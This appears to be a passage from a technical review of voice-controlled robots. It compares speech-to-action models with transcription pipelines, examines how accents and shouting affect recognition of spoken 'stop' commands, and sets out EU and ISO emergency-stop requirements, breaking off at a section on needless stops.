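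A pipeline can also save time by not waiting for the whole sentence. The system in *Premover* (2026) sends partial transcripts to π0.5, so an arm could start reaching for a block while the speaker is still saying where to put it. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a robot arm that became more responsive after its developers dropped a rule that made it wait for three seconds of silence.

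A direct model can be slower than a pipeline once the robot is moving. A pipeline transcribes each command once, but a direct model takes the encoded speech as input every time it recalculates the robot's movements. *VLAS* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct model that produced 2.5 actions per second from speech, compared with 3.6 for a similar model given text. VLAS represents each command with about 300 speech tokens (vectors that the model processes alongside words and images). Speech-π0.5 uses 32, which may be why its speech input adds almost no time.

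The transcript's main advantage is still that people can check it. The developers of the arm in *Integrated Control of Robotic Arm through EMG and Speech* (2024) noticed that the recognizer sometimes transcribed "move right" as "override", so they made "override" trigger the same command. This quick fix only covers mistakes that came up with the people who tested the arm. A transcript can help users too. In *Everything Counts* (2025), a robot showed the recognized words on a screen on its chest, and a man spoke louder, more slowly and more clearly to the robot than to the woman beside him.

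If a robot using a direct model picks up the wrong cup, a tester can type the same instruction and see whether the robot then succeeds, provided the model accepts both speech and text, as VLAS does. The tester could also have the model transcribe the speech. Before its robot training, VLAS could transcribe a standard set of audiobook recordings with a word error rate (WER) of 2.79%, close to Whisper's 2.7%. But a separate transcript doesn't prove that the same words determined the robot's movement.

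### How Speech-π0.5 works

The first component is the encoder from Whisper-large-v3, which training leaves unchanged. It converts a recording into 1,500 vectors. Whisper pads short recordings to 30 seconds, so even a one-word command produces 1,500 vectors, most of them representing silence. A small network then converts these vectors to the format that π0.5 uses for words and images.

The model next compresses the 1,500 vectors into 32 audio tokens. In essence, each token is a weighted average:

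$$z_k = \sum_{n=1}^{1500} a_{kn} v_n$$

Here $v_n$ is the *n*th converted vector, and the weights $a_{kn}$ for each token add up to 1. The model calculates new weights for each recording and learns during training which parts of the speech to emphasize. The VLA can then start without waiting for a recognizer to transcribe the sentence piece by piece.

To teach π0.5 to use these tokens, Nan and colleagues added two small adapters to each of the 18 layers in the model's language part. The adapters are of the type Condado used to adapt Whisper to his own voice. The audio adapter changes how the layer processes the 32 audio tokens, and the task adapter changes how it processes text and actions. With a single adapter, adjustments that improve the arm's movements could damage the model's understanding of speech.

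Training has two stages. In the first, the original π0.5 gets an instruction as text and the new model gets the same instruction as speech. Training adjusts the new components to reduce the squared difference between the two models' outputs, so that spoken and written instructions have much the same effect. This stage used 100,000 instructions in about 30 synthetic voices and left the part of the model that generates movements unchanged.

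The second stage uses demonstrations of robot tasks. It trains both adapters, another adapter in the movement generator, and the network that produces the audio tokens. The audio adapter changes more slowly than the task adapter, to keep the robot training from undoing what the model learned about speech.

### Results on simulated tasks

Nan and colleagues tested the model on two sets of ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Each system attempted every task 50 times, for 500 attempts per condition.

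| System | Voices | Spatial tasks | Object tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription pipeline | Not specified | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| Speech-π0.5 | Training voices | 89.2% | 86.0% |
| Speech-π0.5 | New voices and accents | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| Single adapter | Training voices | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adapter | New voices and accents | 68.4% | 38.0% |

Speech-π0.5 starts faster than the pipeline but fails roughly two and a half to three times as often. The true gap might be smaller, because the pipeline's scores may exclude transcription errors. The table's caption describes the pipeline as "Whisper ASR + π0.5 text oracle", and "oracle" usually means that a model received the correct text.

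Chance could plausibly explain the drops of 3.8 and 1.2 points with new accents. But the paper gives only the average for the ten new voices tested. If there were 50 attempts with each voice, an average of 85.4% could mean that the robot succeeded 89% of the time with nine voices and only 53% with the tenth.

The new voices also came from different software. The training speech came from a generator called Piper, and the test speech from Microsoft's Azure. The two sets therefore differ in sound quality and speaking style as well as in accent, and clearer speech from Azure could have hidden some of the effect of an unfamiliar accent. Generating the familiar accents with Azure as well would help to separate the two. (The section on choosing speakers covers synthetic voices as test material.)

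The study has no separate result for the pipeline on the new accents, so we can't tell which design handles them better. Speech-π0.5 does lose less accuracy on them than the single-adapter version, whose success on Object tasks fell from 69% to 38%. Nan and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting, meaning that the single adapter had learned the training voices too specifically. But the new accents made almost no difference on the Spatial tasks.

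### Tasks that a robot can do without listening

The result is probably uneven because a robot can complete many of these tasks without understanding the instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on LIBERO without instructions. It did well where each scene had only one task, because the arrangement of objects showed what to do. It failed on LIBERO's Goal tasks, which all share one scene, so only the instruction shows whether to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove.

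In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave π0.5 gibberish or empty instructions and found a similar pattern. The bottom row of the table below comes from *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025), which describes ELLSA, another model that acts directly on speech.

| Test | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA trained without instructions | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% |
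| π0.5 with unreadable instructions | 76–79% | 62–72% | 7–12% |
| Speech-π0.5, new voices and accents | 85.4% | 84.8% | Not tested |
| ELLSA, spoken instructions | 90.8% | 95.8% | 86.4% |

The models and their training differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Speech-π0.5 scored 85.4% on Spatial tasks, which is not much higher than the 76% to 79% that π0.5 scored with no usable instruction. ELLSA's 86.4% on Goal tasks is much stronger evidence that a direct model can follow speech, because a robot that ignored the words would nearly always fail those tasks. Tests of accents should therefore use tasks like the Goal tasks.

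Xie and Alanwar's results also suggest why the single adapter did so badly on Object tasks. When they told π0.5 to handle a different object in the scene from the usual one, it completed the new task in 28% of attempts, the usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. A wrong instruction can therefore do more harm than no instruction. If unfamiliar voices made the single-adapter model confuse one object's name with another's, its success could fall in the same way. A misunderstood instruction would matter less on the Spatial tasks, which all share one goal. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has tested the single-adapter model with wrong or missing instructions.

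This problem also affects pipelines. When the text named a different object in view, another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, still carried out the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of attempts on Object tasks. A developer who saw a correct transcript but the wrong movement would know that the recognizer was not at fault.

### VLAS and personal requests

Zhao and colleagues tested VLAS on chains of five simulated tasks and counted how many the robot completed before its first failure.

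| System | Instruction | Average tasks completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | Correct text | 3.80 |
| Text model with Whisper | Synthetic speech | 3.13 |
| VLAS | Synthetic speech | 3.70 |
| VLAS | Speech recorded by 10 people | 3.61 |

Here the direct model, VLAS, clearly beat the pipeline, but it had trained on the dataset's 389 instructions in 500 synthetic voices, while Whisper had no special preparation for robot commands. In Janssens and colleagues' study of five-year-olds, Whisper made almost no mistakes once it had a list of the possible sentences. A similar list might close much of the gap.

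VLAS also uses the speaker's identity. If someone says "Please pick up my cup", the words alone don't identify the cup. A separate module computes a voiceprint, a numerical profile of the voice, and uses it to look up facts about that person in a database. The VLA then receives those facts as text along with the spoken command and the camera images.

On simulated tasks that depended on who owned an object or what the speaker preferred, VLAS succeeded 86.5% of the time with new synthetic voices and 78.6% with recorded ones. Without the lookup, its success rate was 16.0%. The text model succeeded 82.0% of the time with the same lookup. In scenes that neither model had trained on, the text model succeeded more often than VLAS, at 62.2% compared with 55.1%.

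Most of the benefit therefore comes from the database, not from feeding speech into the VLA. As Zhao and colleagues argue, a transcript loses the sound of the voice, but a pipeline can identify the speaker from the same recording and pass on the result as text.

Identifying people by voice risks treating them unequally, because speaker verification has a higher false alarm rate for accents that are rare in the training data. In a family with such an accent, the robot could hand one person's medication to another. The VLAS paper doesn't report results by accent, age or sex, and it gives examples of success on a physical robot arm but no success rate.

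### A cobot trained on 40 synthetic voices

A robot that takes only a few spoken commands doesn't need a vision-language-action model (VLA). For *Assessing Traditional and Deep Learning Voice Recognition Models for Reliable Control* (2026), Kolanur, Khyadad and colleagues trained a recognizer to tell "pick" from "place" and connected it to a collaborative robot. The training data came from 40 synthetic voices with various accents and tones. The recognizer was right on about 93% of 200 test recordings, compared with 89% for the speech recognition toolkit Kaldi and 87% for Vosk, another toolkit.

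The lead over Kaldi amounts to seven or eight recordings. Kaldi and Vosk were also at a disadvantage, because Kolanur and colleagues used general English versions that had not been trained on the two commands. The test recordings came from the same 40-voice dataset as the training data, and the paper doesn't mention setting aside any voices for testing. The 93% may therefore not apply to a new speaker, even a synthetic one.

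The type of error matters more for a robot than the overall score. All 15 mistakes in the detailed results confused the two commands, with eight "picks" recognized as "place" and seven "places" as "pick". A cobot that acted on those results would do the wrong thing each time, whereas a system that rejected unclear speech could ask the operator to repeat the command. In heavy noise, accuracy fell to 84%.

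Kolanur and colleagues report that the recognizer handled people with different accents well, but the table of results they refer to is missing. They also report that the physical cobot completed its tasks, but don't give the number of attempts. They acknowledge that synthetic voices may not cover the range of voices in a factory, and they leave tests with recordings of workers for later.

### Physical robots and groups of speakers

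Studies very rarely report how often a physical robot carries out spoken commands from different groups of speakers. Li and colleagues recommend that future comparisons of speech systems for robots cover the robot's action as well as the transcript. The studies that come closest to this have very few speakers.

*An Interactive Indoor Drone Assistant* (2019) gives separate results for three non-native English speakers who told a drone which room to fly to or whom to visit. It links some errors to the heavier accents of two of the speakers. When the drone couldn't identify the destination, it asked the speaker to repeat the command. *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023) tested recognition with a single non-native speaker, who gave 16 commands ten times each. The system recognized all 160 in quiet conditions and 149 with restaurant-like noise. Because the test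 used only one speaker, it doesn't show whether the system would recognize other accents less accurately.

*ReLI* (2025) has more participants but compares languages, not accents. Success rates on instructions in 11 languages ranged from 92.3% for Igbo to 99.9% for English. Six languages, including Igbo, had only one contributor each, so the differences could easily come from the people or the requests they chose.

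Some evidence about accents appears only in descriptions of the participants. Researchers recruited 70 people for *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of small talk with a robot, and excluded five because the speech recognizer had difficulty with their accents. The results therefore describe people whose speech the robot could mostly recognize.

In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), 29 people, 16 of them non-native English speakers, solved puzzles with a small robot called Misty. The main analysis left out five sessions in which speech recognition failed in more than 60% of the exchanges. Nearly a quarter of the exchanges in the remaining sessions still broke down.

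The study compared a robot that offered encouragement and help with one that responded only when asked. The helpful robot's estimated advantage on one trust scale was 15 points out of 100 when the five failed sessions were excluded and 7 when they were included. Heron and Lau don't say how many of the five people were non-native speakers, so readers can't tell whether the robot failed that group more often. They could have answered that question without another experiment by publishing each person's first language and number of failed exchanges.

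## Spoken stop commands in an emergency

Most tests of speech recognition use calm people who speak close to a microphone. Someone who sees a robot arm swinging toward a colleague is more likely to shout, perhaps from across the room and over the noise of motors. Shouting changes a voice's pitch and vowels as well as its loudness, so a system that recognizes a person's ordinary "stop" may miss the same person's shout.

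### How a shout differs from ordinary speech

Garnier, Smith and Wolfe (2022), in *Lip hyper-articulation in loud voice*, recorded four men and four women holding vowels, first at a comfortable level and then as if addressing someone 20 meters away. The loud vowels were 16 decibels stronger, or about 40 times the sound power. Average pitch rose from 115 to 197 hertz for the men and from 236 to 362 hertz for the women.

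The speakers also opened their mouths wider, and the lowest resonance of the vocal tract rose by 23%. That would raise the resonance in a man's "bed" from about 530 hertz to 650, most of the way to its value in an ordinary "bad". A recognizer can allow for this if the rest of the recording shows that the person is shouting, but a recording of a one-word command contains very little else.

People can't easily shout in their normal voice. When Garnier and colleagues asked the same speakers to get louder without raising their pitch, most found it difficult. Even after practicing for about five minutes, they got only 8 decibels louder.

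Voices also change in milder situations. For *Effect of vocal effort on spectral properties of vowels*, Liénard and Di Benedetto (1999) had ten French speakers say vowels to a listener 0.4, 1.5 and 6 meters away. Their voices were about 9 decibels louder at the farthest distance than at the nearest. With each extra decibel, pitch rose by about 5 hertz and the lowest resonance by about 3.5 hertz, for total increases of roughly 45 and 30 hertz. Some speakers raised their voices more than others, so software can't infer how loud a voice is from distance alone. Background noise has a similar effect. Liénard and Di Benedetto cite work by Junqua, who found that men and women raised their pitch and lowest resonance when speaking in noise, while the second resonance rose only for women.

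Human listeners understand a moderately raised voice well. In the French study, they misidentified about 8% of the vowels at both 1.5 and 6 meters. But according to *Nonlinear vocal phenomena and speech intelligibility* (Anikin, Reby and Pisanski, 2025), shouted speech is less intelligible than ordinary speech played at the same loudness, partly because the harmonics of a high voice can miss the resonances. Some screams have a pitch above 2,000 hertz, which leaves almost no harmonics in the range that distinguishes vowels.

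Roughness in a voice can help listeners. Anikin and colleagues played synthetic vowels to 91 people and asked whether each was one steady vowel or a glide between two. At high pitch, listeners did much better when the voice was rough, because roughness fills in the gaps between harmonics. In recorded words and sentences, rough voices remained easy to understand, but sudden pitch jumps and breaks in the voice made speech much harder to understand. A hoarse roar may therefore be clearer to a human listener than a cracking voice. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on speech recognizers.

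A voice also loses about 6 decibels in the open each time the distance doubles, so it is about 18 decibels quieter at four meters than at half a meter. A shout from four meters would reach the microphone almost as loud as normal speech from half a meter. But it would still have the pitch and vowels of a shout, and indoors there would be more echo.

A robot that checks the speaker's identity before obeying could also ignore its owner's shouts in an emergency. *Shouted Speech Compensation for Speaker Verification Robust to Vocal Effort Conditions* (2020) compares numerical profiles of the same people speaking normally and shouting. The profiles differ so much that verification software can reject a person's shout as a stranger's voice. There is little reason to check identity for "stop", since a bystander may be the first to notice the danger.

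### The BERSt recordings

The most useful test of shouted and distant speech is BERSt, a dataset from *BERSting at the Screams* (Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025). It contains 4,526 clips, or almost four hours of speech, from 98 professional actors. The actors recorded themselves at home on their phones, placed in 19 positions from beside the face to behind a wall. In each position, they spoke, shouted and screamed a phrase while acting one of seven emotions.

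The researchers ran five recognizers on the clips, without any extra training. The table shows their word error rates (WER).

| Recognizer | Spoken | Shouted | Phone near the body | Phone outside the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper turbo | 23% | 37% | 22% | 45% |
| Whisper medium | 24% | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | 31% | 52% | 34% | 53% |
| NVIDIA QuartzNet | 51% | 83% | 55% | 81% |
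| Wav2Vec2 | 62% | 95% | 65% | 93% |

Shouting raised the error rates of all five speech recognition models tested by Tuttösí and colleagues by between 54% and 67% in relative terms. They call the Whisper models the most robust to shouting because those models' error rates rose by about 15 percentage points, compared with 33 for QuartzNet and Wav2Vec2. The Whisper models start from a lower error rate, but they are not much better at coping with the change in the voice.

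Whisper turbo also made more errors on emotional speech, with a WER of 22% for neutral speech, 26% for anger, 34% for fear and 39% for sadness. The actors used the same phrases for every emotion, so the wording can't explain the differences. Many of them acted sadness as loud sobbing, which may be why it had the highest WER. However, nobody has checked whether listeners hear the intended emotions in these recordings, and real fear may sound different from acted fear.

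These percentages don't show how often a robot would miss "stop". The 14 phrases are nonsense, such as "zebra cats walking on lamps", so a recognizer can't use context to guess the next word. Even for neutral speech at normal volume with the phone near the body, Whisper turbo's WER was 18%. Detecting one expected word is easier, and newer recognizers may make fewer errors. But the effect probably has the same direction for "stop", because a single word doesn't provide any context either.

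The data may also exaggerate the gap between spoken and shouted clips. The researchers removed clips in which the phone was too far away to pick up discernible speech. A quiet voice is more likely than a shout to be lost behind a wall, so the remaining spoken clips may come from closer to the phone on average. A recognizer would have failed completely on the removed clips, so leaving them out also makes the results for distant phones look better than they should. The paper gives no separate error rate for people shouting from outside the room, which is the case that matters most in an emergency.

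BERSt also doesn't give error rates by accent. For 26 of the actors, English was not their first language. The others had regional accents from North America, Britain, Ireland and Australia, but the researchers have not labeled these. BERSt therefore doesn't show how shouting changes the gap in error rates between accents. Suppose a recognizer has a WER of 10% for one accent and 20% for another when people speak calmly. If shouting adds 14 points to both rates, the gap stays at 10 points. If it raises both rates by 60%, they become 16% and 32%, and the gap grows to 16 points. The dataset does include each actor's first language, so a rough comparison of native and non-native speakers should be possible without new recordings.

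Shouting might make women and children harder to understand to a greater degree than men, because the harmonics of women's and children's voices are already farther apart. This is only a prediction from the acoustics, and Anikin and colleagues note that within the normal range of speech, women are typically easier to understand than men despite their higher pitch.

### Robots tested with a spoken "stop"

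Several robot papers include a spoken stop command, usually with perfect results from very few people.

The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (December 2025) halts when its recognizer detects the word "stop". In the recognition test, three participants appear to have said the word once each, and the system detected it every time. A system that misses a third of "stop" commands would still get this result about 30% of the time (the section on choosing speakers covers what small samples can show).

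The same arm took an average of 1.41 seconds to stop mid-movement. Even at 25 centimeters per second, it would travel about 35 centimeters in that time. The system sends speech to an online transcription service and polls for the result, so a poor connection could lengthen the delay.

Its restart command is also worrying. After a stop, the arm resumes when the user says "okay", and one of the first things people say after an accident is "Are you okay?" The paper doesn't say whether the system would ignore the word in a question.

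*Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (Oh, Jung and Kim, 2025) describes a Korean robot arm that assembles a puzzle and stops at the word *meomchwo*. It reports a 100% recognition rate for this command and an average response time of 1.2 seconds, including the time the arm takes to slow down, but doesn't give the number of attempts or speakers. Recognition was less accurate for other commands and for speech in general. The system recognized the command for "start" 94% of the time in factory-like noise, and accuracy fell from over 95% at distances up to 1.5 meters to 87% at 2 meters.

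The system accepts a command only if the recognizer's confidence is above 0.9 and the text differs from the expected word by at most two edits. *Meomchwo* ("stop") has only two characters in Korean script, so if the software counts whole characters, any two-character word would meet the edit limit. The strict confidence threshold could exclude the people who most need help. If a frightened person's accented shout scores 0.8, the robot keeps moving even if the recognizer got the word right.

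A high threshold makes sense for "start", because an arm that moves unexpectedly can hurt someone. The threshold for "stop" should be lower, since a needless halt usually wastes a few seconds, while a missed command can cause an injury. But if it is so low that the robot halts whenever someone mentions a bus stop, workers may turn the feature off.

The network is another weak point. Oh and colleagues send one-second pieces of audio to an online version of Whisper, so a word split between two pieces may be incomplete in both. If the connection fails, a local recognizer takes over, which is 78% accurate on basic commands. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for "stop".

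In the 2023 test in *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands*, which had one non-native English speaker, the system recognized "stop robot" and "stop execution" 10 times out of 10, even with restaurant-like noise. With the same noise, it recognized "open tool" and "close tool" only 7 times out of 10. The stop commands may have been easier to recognize because they were longer than a bare "stop" and the recognizer was limited to words the robot needed. Recognized stop commands also skipped the queue of waiting commands, a sensible feature that could be added to other robots. But a person in danger may not remember to say "execution" after "stop".

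Two other systems also had perfect scores. *VITA-E* (2025) reports that a robot obeyed a spoken emergency stop in all 30 trials and switched to a different task when told to in 28 of 30. In the two failures, the model didn't recognize the instruction as a command to act and only gave a spoken reply. If it made the same mistake with "stop", the robot would reply but keep moving.

*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) presents the best design for an emergency. Its robot arm is mounted on a wheelchair and can bring a cup to the user's mouth, so it moves toward someone who may be unable to push it away. A small detector on a laptop constantly listens for "stop" and "pause". It needs no wake word, internet connection or language model, and it sends the command straight to the arm's controller. The arm halted on all 20 attempts, with a median delay of 0.21 seconds after the end of the word. At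 25 centimeters per second, the arm would move about 5 centimeters in that time. However, the speakers were lab members, and a study with wheelchair users is still awaiting ethics approval.

None of these papers describes a test with shouted commands or compares speaker groups. They also report far fewer trials than is usual for other stop devices. *Athena* (2026) describes a rescue robot with a wireless emergency stop, which the researchers switched 1,000 times in each of five settings, including through a building wall. The robot cuts the power if it receives no message for 300 milliseconds, so a lost connection stops it. A robot that relies on a spoken stop carries on if its microphone breaks, because it receives only silence, unless its developers have added a separate check that the microphone works.

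### Saying "stop" again

How much it helps to repeat a missed "stop" depends on whether the misses are spread evenly across speakers.

Suppose a robot misses "stop" half the time for 10% of speakers and 1% of the time for everyone else. The average miss rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.059$$

or 5.9%. A developer who knows only this average might treat two attempts as independent and multiply 5.9% by itself, which predicts that the robot will miss both attempts 0.35% of the time. But the same person makes both attempts, so the correct calculation squares each group's miss rate first:

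$$0.1 \times 0.5^2 + 0.9 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.025$$

The true figure is 2.5%, about seven times the prediction. The error grows with every attempt.

| Attempts | All missed, predicted from the average | All missed, calculated by group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.25% |

In general, the chance that a robot misses the same speaker twice equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in miss rates between speakers. Squaring the average alone is correct only if the robot misses everyone equally often. A test's average can't show whether it does, however many recordings the test includes, so developers need to publish miss rates for individual speakers.

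A first miss also makes it more likely that the speaker belongs to the poorly served group. If 1,000 people each say "stop" once, the robot misses 50 from that group and 9 from the rest. When those 59 people try again, it misses 25 of the 50 and almost none of the 9. One miss therefore raises the chance that the next attempt will fail from 5.9% to about 43%.

If a person needs 1.5 seconds to notice that the robot is still moving and say "stop" again, a robot traveling at 1 meter per second covers another 1.5 meters. With a further response delay of 1.2 seconds, as in the Korean system, it would travel a total of 2.7 meters after the first attempt failed, compared with about 1.7 meters for a delay of 0.21 seconds.

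On average, missed commands would add 1.5 meters of robot travel per emergency for the poorly served group and 1.5 centimeters for everyone else. One in eight people in the first group would have to say "stop" at least four times, and the robot would travel at least 4.5 extra meters before stopping.

Even this calculation may be optimistic, because it assumes that a speaker's second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In the study of older adults with Alexa speakers, retries succeeded much less often than first attempts. Many people also speak louder after a failure, which BERSt suggests could make recognition worse. If the poorly served speakers' second attempts failed 70% of the time after a miss, the share of people missed twice would rise from 2.5% to about 3.5%. But a louder voice could help if the first attempt was too quiet for the microphone. Researchers could test this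 by having people repeat a missed "stop" as they naturally would, with the robot's motors running.

A way to stop the robot without speaking helps much more than a second spoken attempt. Suppose everyone also has a switch that fails 1% of the time, for reasons unrelated to their voice. For the poorly served group, the chance that both the first "stop" and the switch fail is 0.5%, compared with 25% for two spoken attempts. The switch has to suit the user, though, so some people may need one operated by head movement instead of a button.

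Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, reach a similar conclusion for a robot that would hold patients in position during a breast X-ray, when radiation prevents staff from supporting them by hand. The patients have limited upper-body strength, so a spoken "stop" may be their easiest way to halt the robot's arms. The researchers examined what could go wrong at each step of the procedure, such as a missing, late or unrequested response. They list both unrecognized and delayed stop requests as hazards, and they call for more than one way to stop the robot, including at least one that meets safety standards (see the section on what a stop function must guarantee).

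### Recorded incidents

A brief web search found no documented injury caused by a robot that missed a spoken "stop". The closest case, which was harmless, appears in *Found An Interesting Glitch*, an undated post on a hobby robotics forum. The owner of a robot called Gizmo writes that it obeyed every spoken command except "stop", which was "a little disconcerting" when it was leaving the room. Synthiam, the company behind the software, replied with advice to use commands of more than one word and to avoid yelling or talking quickly. That advice is reasonable for everyday use but hard to follow in an emergency.

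Fortune (2023), citing The Information, reported that a robot at Tesla's Texas factory pinned an engineer against a surface and dug its claws into the engineer's back and arm. The engineer had thought the robot was switched off. Another worker hit an emergency stop button, and the engineer got free. The account doesn't mention a voice command.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that spoken stops are safe. Few robots may rely on them so far, and a missed "stop", like a missed wake word, often leaves no record. Accident reports may not help either. The one Tesla filed with the county listed a "laceration, cut or open wound", which wouldn't show whether anyone had shouted at the machine. If a robot saved the last few seconds of sound whenever someone pressed its emergency stop, investigators could check whether the person had said "stop" first.

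## What a stop function must guarantee

A robot can recognize "stop" from every speaker in a test and still not have an emergency stop in the legal sense. In Europe, the main rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. (Older summaries give 14 January, the date before a correction.)

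The regulation excludes machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories and many household appliances, so an experimental robot arm or a robot vacuum cleaner may not have to comply.

### The emergency-stop rules

Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III requires a machine to have at least one emergency stop device unless a stop wouldn't reduce the risk or the machine is portable and people hold or guide it by hand. The table applies the main requirements to a robot that people can stop only by voice.

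| Requirement | Voice-only stop |
|---|---|
| People can easily see and identify the control | A microphone doesn't look like a stop control or show which word works |
| People can reach it quickly | Good for someone whose hands are full or trapped, poor for someone whose "stop" the recognizer misses |
| It works at all times and in every operating mode | Noise, a muted microphone or a lost connection can disable it |
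| It ends the danger as quickly as possible without adding new risks | Saying and recognizing the word takes time |
| The stop holds until someone deliberately releases it | Software can do this |
| Releasing the stop permits a restart but doesn't cause one | Software can do this too |

The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* breaks the last rule, because saying "okay" after a stop both releases the stop and restarts the arm. To comply, the arm would need a separate command or button to restart.

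Under the regulation, losing a network connection must not create a hazard, so an arm that relies on online transcription, as this one does, would have to halt whenever the connection dropped. The paper cites a stopping delay of under 1.5 seconds as proof that such robots don't compromise hardware safety, but a short delay doesn't help if the command never reaches the robot.

Even a stop that passes every test in the table is only a backup under the regulation. The manufacturer still has to make the machine safe in other ways, for example by keeping people away from moving parts.

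### How reliable a button is

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference system with an emergency stop button, a safety controller and two switches that cut the power. Its calculated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 per billion hours of operation.

Speech tests count failures per command, so comparing the two takes an extra step. Suppose staff test the button once a year. A fault that appears at a random time then goes unnoticed for about six months (4,380 hours) on average, so the chance that the button is out of order when somebody needs it is roughly

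$$7.35 \times 10^{-9} \times 4{,}380 \approx 0.00003$$

or one in 31,000. A speech detector that misses 1% of "stops" is about 300 times as likely to fail, and for some speakers the miss rate could be much higher.

The Siemens figure covers only the equipment, though. It leaves out the chance that the person can't reach the button, which is the best argument for adding a spoken stop.

### Different operators and their voices

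Section 1.1.6 of the European Union regulation requires manufacturers to adapt the interface to "the foreseeable characteristics of the operators". In most workplaces, a manufacturer can foresee a range of accents and pitches, and often some speech disorders. A voice interface that works for only some of the staff is hard to reconcile with this rule. But the rule is one of several ergonomic principles for reducing strain and stress, and it doesn't limit how much performance may differ between groups of speakers. Under the same section, some machines with self-evolving behavior should also respond to people appropriately, for example with words or gestures, but this provision doesn't address whether people can stop the machine by voice.

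More specific rules on bias may not come for some time. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, explain that the EU's AI Act has binding requirements on data and bias for high-risk systems. In May 2026, lawmakers agreed that those requirements would no longer apply directly to machinery and its AI safety components, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to write replacements. The stated aim was to avoid duplicate rules, and manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime. Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain.

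They also write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. That is true for bias, but the regulation does have some rules on machine learning. Safety components with self-evolving behavior based on machine learning must go through a special conformity assessment, and a machine must not learn new settings that could create a hazard. This could rule out a "stop" detector that keeps adapting to its owner's voice if it gets worse at recognizing other people's voices.

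Manufacturers of some of these systems must also keep data on safety-related decisions for a year so that authorities can check compliance. This data could include evidence of a missed "stop", but only if the system records the sounds it rejects.

### Emergency stops and spoken pauses

Manufacturers usually design emergency stops to ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). The standard applies to all machines, whatever their energy source, with nearly the same two exceptions as the regulation. It defines an emergency stop device as a "manually actuated control device", so a microphone doesn't qualify, however accurate the speech recognizer is. The standard isn't a law, but a manufacturer who relied on voice alone would have to show another way of meeting the legal requirements.

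ISO 13850 also requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. Shouting "stop" might count as one action, but a robot that needs a wake word has to detect that word and then the command. The standard allows either a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, or a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.

A spoken "pause" better fits what the Machinery Regulation calls an operational stop, which leaves the motors powered but requires the machine to monitor and maintain the stop. This suits someone who wants a robot to wait while they move a cup.

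*NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* describes a remotely controlled robot with both kinds of control.

The 2023 NimbRo paper uses the term "emergency stop" for two different controls. The first is a wireless control that makes the arms hold their position and lets people push the robot's base around. The second is a button on the robot that cuts the battery power and shuts down everything, including the computer. A spoken command could reasonably trigger the first, as long as the second doesn't depend on speech. The manufacturer should call the spoken command a pause, because people may rely on anything labeled "emergency stop".

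### Voice in robot standards

Standards for particular kinds of robot give little specific guidance on speech. The industrial standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes service robots, consumer products, medical robots and aids for people with physical impairments.

*Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is due to replace ISO's 2014 standard, *Robots and robotic devices*, which covers robots that help people "irrespective of age or capability". The 2024 draft of the new ISO standard has headings for stopping, user interfaces, manual controls and unauthorized use, but none for voice. Its general requirements for interfaces could apply to a microphone.

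The ISO draft also excludes robots that are medical devices. A feeding arm on a wheelchair could therefore fall outside both standards, although its user may need a spoken stop more than a factory worker does. Medical robots have their own standards.

### When to act on a possible "stop"

A designer who adds a spoken stop has to decide how certain the software must be before the robot halts. Let *p* be the probability that someone really wants the robot to stop. If the robot carries on, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a missed stop, $C_{miss}$. If it halts, the expected cost is $(1-p)$ times the cost of a needless stop, $C_{false}$. Halting is the better choice when

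$$(1-p)\,C_{false} < p\,C_{miss}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false} + C_{miss}}$$

If a missed stop is 99 times as bad as a needless one, the threshold for stopping is 1%. By the same formula, a threshold of 90% makes sense only if a needless stop is nine times as bad as a missed one. The Korean puzzle-building arm acts on a command only when its confidence is above 0.9, which is hard to justify for "stop" if that confidence is a true probability.

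A speech recognizer's score for "stop" often differs from the real probability that the speaker said it. For example, a recognizer might give an accented "stop" a score of 0.005 when the real probability is 30%, and the robot would then miss the command even with a threshold of 0.01. Developers therefore need to check, for each speaker group, how often sounds with a given score turn out to be real stop commands.

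The probability also depends on how rare those commands are. Suppose one in 1,000 of the sounds that the software scores is a real "stop". For the probability to reach 1%, a sound like the one it heard must be about ten times as common among real "stop" commands as among the other sounds. A clear "shop" might reach 1%, but a slamming door probably wouldn't.

### The cost of needless stops

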